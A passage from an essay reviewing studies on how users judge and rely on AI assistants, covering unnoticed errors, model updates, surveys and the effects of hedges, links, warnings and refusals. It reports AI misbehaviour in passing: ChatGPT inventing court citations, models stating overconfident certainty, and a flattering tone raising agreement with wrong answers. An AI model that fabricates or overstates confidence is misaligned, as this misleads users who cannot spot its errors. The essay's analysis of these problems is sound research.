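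A made-up example shows how large the effect can be and how much it depends on noticing errors. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. Each new user asks five questions, then leaves for good if they noticed two or more errors. Those who stay ask many more questions. Every user estimates the assistant's accuracy as the share of its answers in which they noticed no error.

| | Users notice every error | Users notice one error in five |
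|---|---|---|
| Share who leave | 26% | 1.5% |
| Average estimate among those who leave | 55% | 59% |
| Eventual estimate among those who stay | 80% | 96% |
| Average estimate among all users | 73% | 95% |

If users notice every error, a quarter of them leave after an unlucky start, and the average opinion of the assistant ends up 7 points too low. If they notice one in five, almost nobody leaves, and the average opinion ends up 15 points too high. The few who leave still underrate the assistant because of the hot stove effect, but many more users now overrate it. In theory, continued use should teach them how accurate the assistant is, but they mistake most of its errors for correct answers.

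Denrell showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) that the effect also occurs when a bad impression makes people use something less rather than quit altogether. A user who goes from ten tax questions a week to one will need ten times as long to collect the same evidence that the assistant is better than they think. Restricting an assistant to certain tasks is sensible if it is bad at the others, but it also stops the user from discovering that it isn't bad at them, or that it has improved.

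Users who stay may also become worse at spotting errors. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. In each session, participants discussed some items with a GPT-4o chatbot and then judged new items alone. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

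According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detecting fake news even as their performance declined. The researchers classified a fifth of participants as having drifted from judging for themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance.

Rani and colleagues tested the chatbot beforehand on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so the study does not show how people react to a chatbot's errors. It comes closer to showing what happens to people who see hardly any. All the participants used the chatbot, so boredom or waning effort could also explain some of the decline. But if practice with a reliable assistant does weaken people's own judgment, they will become less likely over time to catch the errors that remain.

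### When the model changes

Companies frequently replace the model behind a chat assistant, which makes users' past experience with the assistant less useful. *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026), an opinion piece from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape, weight and edge. A cook would have to relearn the knife after each change and would find it hard to trust.

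Suppose a user has seen an assistant answer 50 tax questions and get 10 wrong. An update then cuts its error rate on tax questions from 20% to 5%, and the user finds one error in the next 20 answers. If they count all 70 answers equally, they will estimate the error rate at 11 ÷ 70, or about 16%, which is about three times the true rate. They would get a much better estimate by ignoring the answers from before the update. But if the update had improved only the assistant's writing style, ignoring the first 50 answers would discard most of their evidence about its accuracy.

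Users rarely know which of these has happened. A company may announce that its new model is more accurate overall, but users can infer little from this about its accuracy on tax law in their own country. Experience also goes out of date, as the reversal between Python and JavaScript in invented packages showed, so a user who has learned where to be careful may be careful in the wrong place a year later.

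Updates also make the hot stove effect more harmful. Someone who gave up on an assistant in 2024 may have judged it correctly then but be wrong now because it has since improved. Forgetting old errors is reasonable when the model has changed. It makes less sense for the users in Nielsen's blog post, who regain trust when they open a new chat, because a new chat normally runs on the same model.

### What users say they do

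Evidence about months of real use comes mainly from surveys. In the survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, about half of the participants reported unchanged trust. Some participants went back to searching the web, and one had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as before. About 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One of them trusted ChatGPT fully when a mistake would not matter and rather less when the answer had to be right.

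More users seem to have responded by checking ChatGPT's answers than by leaving. In the same survey, 38% said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Participants probably overstated how much they checked, since some who said they checked everything also said they relied on ChatGPT's summaries without checking them. In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which the paper cites, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

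Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US who had received false or misleading answers from ChatGPT. Afterwards, 54.1% continued to use it as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. The last figure is probably too low, because the researchers recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, which excluded anyone who had quit earlier.

The interviews help explain what "less" means. Eight interviewees said they had cut down on using ChatGPT for the task in which it had misled them. Three carried on as before because they used it for very simple tasks, where they could easily spot a mistake. If the survey respondents behaved similarly, many of the 38.6% were cutting back on particular tasks rather than gradually abandoning ChatGPT. This would count against the prediction that people turn away from the whole system.

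Errors did not always lower participants' stated trust. Four interviewees said inaccurate answers had lowered their trust. Others had started with little trust and gained more as they found the tool useful, even though it had given them false answers. Some reported no change because they had never expected it to be right all the time.

The survey also found that people who checked every answer tended to reduce their use of ChatGPT, while those who checked only sometimes tended to keep using it as before. People who check every answer may find more errors, and they also save less time. Evans made this complaint about tables in which he had to verify each number. It is equally possible that people who already doubted ChatGPT both checked more and used it less.

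### Regular users who distrust their tools

Programmers are a useful group to study because faulty code often fails visibly, so they notice more errors than someone reading about pension law. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents said they had to deal with AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). More of them distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%).

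Even so, the share of respondents using AI in their work rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Our World in Data points out that the 2026 survey used different wording for the question, so its figures may not be directly comparable with these.

The 2025 figures imply that many people use AI tools they distrust. Of the respondents, 79% used AI and 46% distrusted its accuracy. Even if all of the 21% who did not use AI distrusted it, that leaves at least 25% of all respondents, or nearly a third of users, who distrusted the accuracy of tools they were using. The calculation is approximate because not everyone answers every question in such a survey.

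In another article on the 2025 results, Stack Overflow reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Frequent use may build trust, but people who trust a tool also have more reason to use it every day, and those who had the worst experiences may have stopped using it. About half of the daily users did not say they trusted AI, even though they used it every day.

The rise in use doesn't rule out an effect of errors on programmers' reliance. The tools improved considerably over these years, and some employers expect their staff to use AI, so use could have risen even if every error put people off. Programmers can also test code before relying on it, which makes it less risky to accept a suggestion from a source they distrust. Someone who tests every suggestion thoroughly may be relying on the tool to exactly the right degree, and would appear in the survey as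 a distrustful daily user. The respondents are also not a random sample, since frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

The figures are evidence against the simple version of algorithm aversion, in which people see a system make mistakes, lose confidence in it and stop using it. Many programmers have evidently seen AI tools make mistakes and lost confidence in them, but still use them. The 2015 participants could switch to their own forecasts at no extra effort, whereas a programmer who rejects an AI tool has to write the code.

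Lawyers have had less excuse for carrying on as before, because they can check in a legal database whether a case exists. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The fine was reported worldwide, but other lawyers later made the same mistake. A public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists hundreds of later cases involving invented material.

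Publicity about errors did not end them, but the number of cases is weak evidence of how lawyers react to their own errors. Far more lawyers now use AI than in 2023, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented citations, so the count could rise even if each lawyer had become more careful. Most of the lawyers counted had probably only heard about such errors happening to someone else. The count also leaves out any lawyer who found an invented case in a draft and has looked up every citation since.

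## Whether hedges, sources and refusals can replace feedback

Someone who asks a chat assistant about pension law may never learn that the answer was wrong, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case usually hears about it from a judge. Without such feedback, users can match their reliance to the assistant's accuracy only if something else helps them tell good answers from bad ones, such as hedged wording, links to sources, a warning that the assistant makes mistakes, or a refusal to answer.

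A hedge is informative only if it appears in a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and says "I'm not sure" in 5 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. Half of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 6% of the others (5 of 90). A user who checks only the 10 hedged answers will catch 5 of the 10 errors. If the assistant hedged 10 answers at random, checking them would catch one error on average.

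### How much a model's wording conveys

Researchers can often read the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer, but users rarely see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information reaches users. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

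The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one when the models explained their answers in their usual way. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Model's own probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (exam questions) | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 (exam questions) | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini (trivia) | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while readers did little better than chance at telling them apart. These models are old, but the gap is large. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. That result is weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% right.

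In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their actual probability. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found an even stronger response to wording. People relied on none of the answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

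Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used an assistant whose hedges always matched, so this only simulates one, but it suggests that people can make good use of accurate hedges.

Participants who saw exam questions also had to answer them. Matching the wording to the model's probability improved their estimates but did not make their answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. An accurate hedge can show people that an answer is doubtful, but they still need a way to find a better one.

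Models also don't hedge very accurately by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies that found that models favour decisive answers over hedged ones, and that their stated confidence averages 94% regardless of how good their explanations are. In one study, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people may need it most. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, because developers tune models towards the answers people prefer, which tend to have long, detailed explanations. Another study in the review improved models' hedging with extra training, so the problem may be fixable.

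### Hedges that make people check

Even a hedge that carries no information can help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

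| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Did their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

Participants agreed with the AI less often and answered more accurately when it said "I'm not sure" than when it never hedged, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

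Surprisingly, a random hedge improved accuracy. If participants had simply followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy in this experiment would have stayed the same. A rough calculation from the table's averages suggests that they became more selective. Their agreement with the AI's wrong answers fell from about 67% to 52%, while their agreement with its right answers stayed above 90%.

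The most likely explanation is that the hedges led people to check the answers. Participants in the "I'm not sure" group reported doing their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. But they were almost as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so seeing occasional hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

The benefit of hedges would be smaller with a more accurate assistant. If users reject 15 more of every 100 wrong answers and replace them with right ones, they gain 7.5 correct answers per 100 questions when the assistant is wrong half the time, but only 1.5 when it is wrong 10% of the time. First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), which gives companies a reason to avoid hedging.

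More detailed signals of uncertainty can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from a model that was right half the time. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Highlighted words made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step made them search the web less and check the linked pages less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

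The scores came from ordinary methods, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so better scores might have helped more. But people may also have treated a detailed display as a sign that someone had already checked the answers. Kim and colleagues' vague hedge may have worked better because it gave people no details to study.

### Links and easy search

A link helps only if the page supports the answer and the user reads it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they had drawn on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but they opened a link for only 31–35%. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Polished footnotes that led nowhere, like those in Eickhoff's cancer example, would easily mislead such a reader.

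Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which pages 199 participants visited while answering six factual questions. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search for the question. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, all with working links. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and could also use other websites or AI tools.

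Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for every question and 63 visited none. Participants were less likely to visit such pages if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they did (p = .922). In their comments, most participants said they checked selectively, often when an answer sounded wrong, but this intuition evidently did not help them pick out the wrong answers. The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

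Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate either. This result probably understates how much searching helps in general, because the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Venezuela had the most plant diversity in South America after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia also ranked Venezuela higher. A web search would be much better at exposing an invented court case. However, chat assistants increasingly search the web before they answer, and they may have copied some of their remaining errors from it.

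Participants who made more use of other AI tools were more accurate. But individual participants did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so people who seek a second AI opinion may be more accurate anyway. Asking another assistant also gives little protection if both draw on the same misleading pages.

People who felt more familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often. This seems to conflict with what the ChatGPT users said, that they caught errors mainly on subjects they knew. But the questions depended on small details, and feeling familiar with animals is very different from Evans's professional knowledge of smartphones.

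For half of the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. These participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who saw the same information in a neutral tone (p = .030). Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it.

### General warnings

Many chat products always display a notice that the assistant can make mistakes. The notice appears with right and wrong answers alike, so users cannot tell from it which ones to doubt. At best, it could make them more careful in general, as random hedges seem to have done.

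In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a similar warning in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did this alone in one session and with advice from a simulated AI in another. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and then 90% again. Before the second session, the researchers told everyone the AI was good but made some errors. They also told half the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

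To measure performance, Peters and Scharlau used signal detection theory, a method for separating people's ability to tell two things apart from their general preference for one answer. For the pictures, the measure can be written as

*d′* = z(share of fake pictures called fake) − z(share of real pictures called fake),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means guessing, and a *d′* of 2 corresponds to getting about 84% of both kinds right. The table shows how much *d′* changed between the session without advice and the session with it.

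| | Told to stay sceptical | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| When the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |

Participants who received the warning followed 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% for those who did not receive it, so the warning did not clearly protect people from wrong advice. It also slightly reduced the benefit they got from right advice.

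As the advice got worse, participants reported less trust and more distrust, and neither rating recovered when the advice improved. Their performance did return to its earlier level, which suggests they were using the advice much as before. Judged by the ratings alone, the errors would have seemed to have a lasting effect on reliance.

These results may not apply directly to chat assistants, because the advice was a one-word label and participants saw the warning only at the start. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance on a language model. They also cite one by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown beforehand did not change people's attitudes to a model's answers. A warning may work better when people see it while they are deciding.

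### Refusing to answer

Refusals can help even users who ignore every warning, because those users never see the withheld answers. Suppose the assistant in the first example declined the ten questions instead of hedging its answers. It would then give 90 answers with 5 wrong, instead of 100 with 10 wrong. Users would also lose five right answers. This trade is attractive for drug doses but much less so for recipes.

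Refusals may also affect how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

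The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, then saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often participants switched to it.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
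|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of refusals differed significantly between experts and non-experts (p = .016), although the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, not on how well they chose before seeing advice. Non-experts may have felt that the AI had left them without help they needed.

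Wolczynski and colleagues think that refusals spared the experts some of the effort of comparing the AI's judgment with their own. Experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined (2.14 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). But the researchers estimate that this reduction raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

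The experts who always received advice became less willing to take it. Among those whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later. The experts who experienced refusals showed no such fall. If the decline is real, people can come to rely on a system less without seeing it make an error. Studies that follow users over time therefore cannot attribute falling use to algorithm aversion unless they include a comparison group that sees no errors.

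The evidence for this decline is limited because it comes from a small part of the sample and could be due to chance (p = .082). Sound advice can also look like an error to someone who disagrees with it, and the AI that always gave advice sometimes urged people to abandon a good choice. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

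### When raising use does harm

Researchers who study algorithm aversion usually want people to use algorithms more. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion. The average effect was small (0.23 standard deviations), but changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55). The approaches they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

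Such measures would have helped in the 2015 experiments, because participants made too little use of a model that outperformed them. But the measures would raise people's use of an algorithm whether or not it was right. In the earlier example, the assistant was better than the website on cookery (98% against 80%) but worse on tax (70% against 80%). If a message persuades people to move ten questions from the website to the assistant, they gain about two right answers when the questions are about cookery but lose one when they are about tax.

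Users who notice their assistant's tax errors might resist a message saying that other people find the assistant useful. Users who miss most of the errors already overrate the assistant, and the message makes them overrate it more. It also gives them little new information if those other people have missed the same errors.

Other ways of making a system more appealing carry a similar risk. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a friendly tone increased agreement with wrong answers. People are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its output, but they can correct only the errors they recognise.

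A remedy for unnoticed errors should therefore widen the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. Payment and feedback did this in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, and first-person hedges seem to have done it in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The overall rate of use can be misleading. For example, random refusals made self-rated experts more willing to take advice, which helped them because all the advice was sound. With bad advice, the same increase would have made their decisions worse.
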